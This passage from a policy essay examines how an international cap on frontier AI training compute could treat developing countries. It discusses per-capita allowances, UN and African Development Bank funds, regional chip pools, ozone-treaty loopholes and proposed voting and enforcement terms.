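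Deadlines can differ too. A country without a working regulator could have several extra years to set up licensing and reporting, and a regional body could provide inspectors in the meantime.

The limit on training itself is much harder to vary by country. Climate negotiators often compare emissions per person, and an AI treaty could in theory allow each country a certain amount of training per inhabitant. Suppose the allowance were 10¹⁷ operations per person. India, with about 1.4 billion people, could train a model with 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations, about seven times the estimate for GPT-4. Barbados, with about 280,000 people, could use 2.8 × 10²², less than a hundredth of the training compute for DeepSeek-V3. If a model of a certain size is dangerous, it is just as dangerous in a country with many inhabitants. The allowance would therefore be unfair to small states and would not improve safety.

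A common ceiling near the present frontier treats latecomers better, since at first it would bind only the leaders. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the UN's scientific panel on AI found that countries can use existing systems, adapt open-weight models or build narrower ones for particular tasks, while guardrails apply to frontier models. This suggests that most countries would lose little under such a ceiling. It gives less support to a low ceiling, since a country can adapt only models that others have been allowed to train.

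### Sums sought and sums pledged

In New Delhi in February 2026, Guterres called for $3 billion for his proposed fund. He said this was less than 1% of one technology company's annual revenue, according to Anews' *UN chief calls for $3B global AI fund to support developing nations* (2026). Berliner Zeitung points out that the Bridgetown declaration, nine months later, named no donors.

Other schemes are also at an early stage. iAfrica's *G20 Summit In Johannesburg Delivers Digital Inclusion Fund* reports that the G20's business forum in Johannesburg produced a fund for African start-ups in November 2025. The African Development Bank and the UN Development Programme launched an "AI 10 Billion Initiative" in Nairobi in February 2026. In October, UNDP (2026) was still describing talks to move it "from launch to delivery". Whitehead's (2026) *AfDB and UNDP Move AI 10 Billion Into Implementation*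 reports that work will begin in five countries.

| Scheme | Sum sought | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| UN Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building | $3 billion in initial pledges | No donors named by 23 November 2026 |
| AI 10 Billion Initiative | $10 billion, as its name implies | Preparing to start in October 2026 |
| B20 Digital Inclusion Fund (not only for AI) | $100 million | Main investors not settled in November 2025 |
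| Regional chip pools | None stated | Proposed at Bridgetown |

Private investors put $258.7 billion of venture capital into AI in 2025, according to OECD figures in Khaleej Times' *61% of the world’s venture capital now goes to AI* (2026). The UN is seeking about 1% of that amount.

Even if the UN fund reached its $3 billion target, it would not make anyone a frontier developer. A third of that money could buy about 32,000 H100s at 2025 prices, or about 250 for each of some 130 developing countries. The buildings, power and staff to run them would be extra. With 250 chips, a country could train a model using 10²⁴ operations in about four months, which is enough for a useful model in a national language.

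Ten countries that pooled their chips would have 2,500 in total. Pooling adds no computing power, but a run that would take one country alone a year would take five weeks on the shared machines, and the ten could hire one good team of engineers instead of ten weak ones. According to Xinhua, the participants at Bridgetown wanted such pools to give every country a basic level of compute. Whether a pool also gives its users power depends on who owns it and who decides whose jobs run first. If votes were proportional to financial contributions, Brazil could dominate a Latin American pool, much as Germany and France could dominate a laboratory with the same voting rule. A pool in Brazil would also need American export licences unless its owner was American. An agreement that promises regional pools should therefore promise the licences as well.

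It may be better to fund data before chips. The UN panel concluded that data can be reused more than anything else a country invests in, yet receives the least money. According to a Gates Foundation report cited in Khaleej Times, leading speech-recognition systems make errors less than 6% of the time in English and more than 60% in Yoruba. More GPUs in Lagos would not reduce those errors unless someone also recorded and transcribed enough Yoruba.

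Shared testing centres would be cheaper. The UN's capacity-building network already has 27 centres in five regions, according to WAM (2026), though these are centres of excellence and not yet safety laboratories. Giving each centre $10 million a year, about the average budget of a national AI safety institute, would cost $270 million a year, or $810 million over three years, a little over a quarter of the fund. Business Standard's *AI Summit declaration urges democratising resources and trusted AI systems* describes a "Trusted AI Commons", the shared collection of tools and benchmarks agreed in New Delhi, which the centres could use. Both the Commons and the G20's "AI for Africa" platform for sharing compute and data are voluntary, so no member can demand anything from either.

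*Engaging the UN Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence for the Global South* (Danish, 2026) suggests testing such promises with properly monitored international indicators of countries' access to AI and their share of its benefits. Since inspectors will count chips to check that latecomers obey the limits, someone should also count the chips, staff and hours of model use that the leaders promised to provide.

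### Loopholes and bought consent

People who fear catastrophe have good reason to distrust special terms for latecomers. If Kenya could train models that are illegal in the United States, an American company might open a subsidiary in Nairobi to train them there. The ozone treaty had this problem. While developing countries could still make CFCs legally, smugglers sold some in countries that had banned them. In 2018, years after production should have ended everywhere, scientists reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions fell again once the findings were public and China had tightened enforcement.

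The ozone layer could withstand some cheating because the damage adds up slowly, and giving a small country ten extra years did little harm. A limit meant to prevent an uncontrollable AI system is different because a single training run might produce one. If ten exempt countries each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 1% a year and nearly 10% over a decade. These figures are invented, but the risk would grow with each exempt country that had enough chips, and people in other countries could not escape it.

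An exemption would also permit more capable models over time. If training methods become three times as efficient each year, a training run of 10²⁴ operations five years from now could produce a model that would take about 2.4 × 10²⁶ operations today. A grace period that looked harmless when the agreement was signed could therefore allow a dangerous model before it ended.

A permanent exemption from a limit that actually prevents catastrophe cannot satisfy both sides. It also would not serve latecomers well, because the states with the weakest defences would suffer from a disaster in an exempt neighbour. The same is true of a right to download every model, however dangerous, and of a veto that lets any state block a tighter limit.

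Critics worry that a fund could buy poor governments' signatures without changing who makes the decisions. A white paper by the Emirates Foundation and others, reported in Khaleej Times, describes a ladder from access to AI, through adopting, adapting and creating it, to governing it. Aid that stops at access leaves the recipient on the bottom rung. The paper also notes that most grants last one to three years, while institutions take a decade to build. A country could therefore accept a permanent limit in return for help that ends years before its institutions are built.

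Several terms would ease both fears:

- **One ceiling, with different deadlines for paperwork.** No country could train above the line, but a latecomer well below it would have more time to set up licensing. Any extra time would depend on who owns and uses the model as well as where the chips are, so an American company could not borrow Kenya's.
- **Double majorities, with an emergency brake.** Lasting changes would need a majority of both leaders and latecomers. A small technical body, with members from both groups, could tighten the limit at once for 90 days, after which the change would lapse unless both majorities confirmed it.
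- **Penalties for donors that do not pay.** The ozone treaty lets developing countries ask for relief when money fails to arrive. That would be reckless for a limit on catastrophic risk. The limit should stay in force, and the state in default should lose its vote or see its own companies' ceiling fall.
- **Expiry dates on privileges.** An AI treaty could keep its safety limit permanent but make the leaders' reserved seats, and their right to go on using models above the ceiling, expire unless latecomers agreed to renew them. Latecomers would then keep the kind of pressure that the non-nuclear states gave up in 1995.
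- **Chip pools that are open to inspectors.** One regional site is easier to check than ten national ones, and its members gain machines that they could not afford alone.

The emergency brake still requires some trust, because a leading state could use repeated 90-day limits to hold up a competitor. The body should therefore have to publish its reasons for each limit, except for hazardous details, which it should have to show to a few security-cleared scientists whom the latecomers choose. Safety advocates may dislike double majorities, since latecomers could refuse to confirm a necessary limit. But the leaders have at least as much reason to refuse, because the limit would stop their companies first.

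Governments have not yet tried to negotiate such terms. Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, reports that the states behind the September call want testing of frontier AI to be mandatory. That would bind the leaders first and so pass the test on restriction. The votes, dues and guarantees of any oversight body are still undecided, so this is a good time for latecomers to bargain over them. At Bridgetown, Mottley said every country should have the chance to build, test and use AI on its own terms. A strict common ceiling would still allow each country to use and test AI, and to build anything below the ceiling. A country could not set its own terms for the few models above the ceiling, though it could have a full vote on the common ones.
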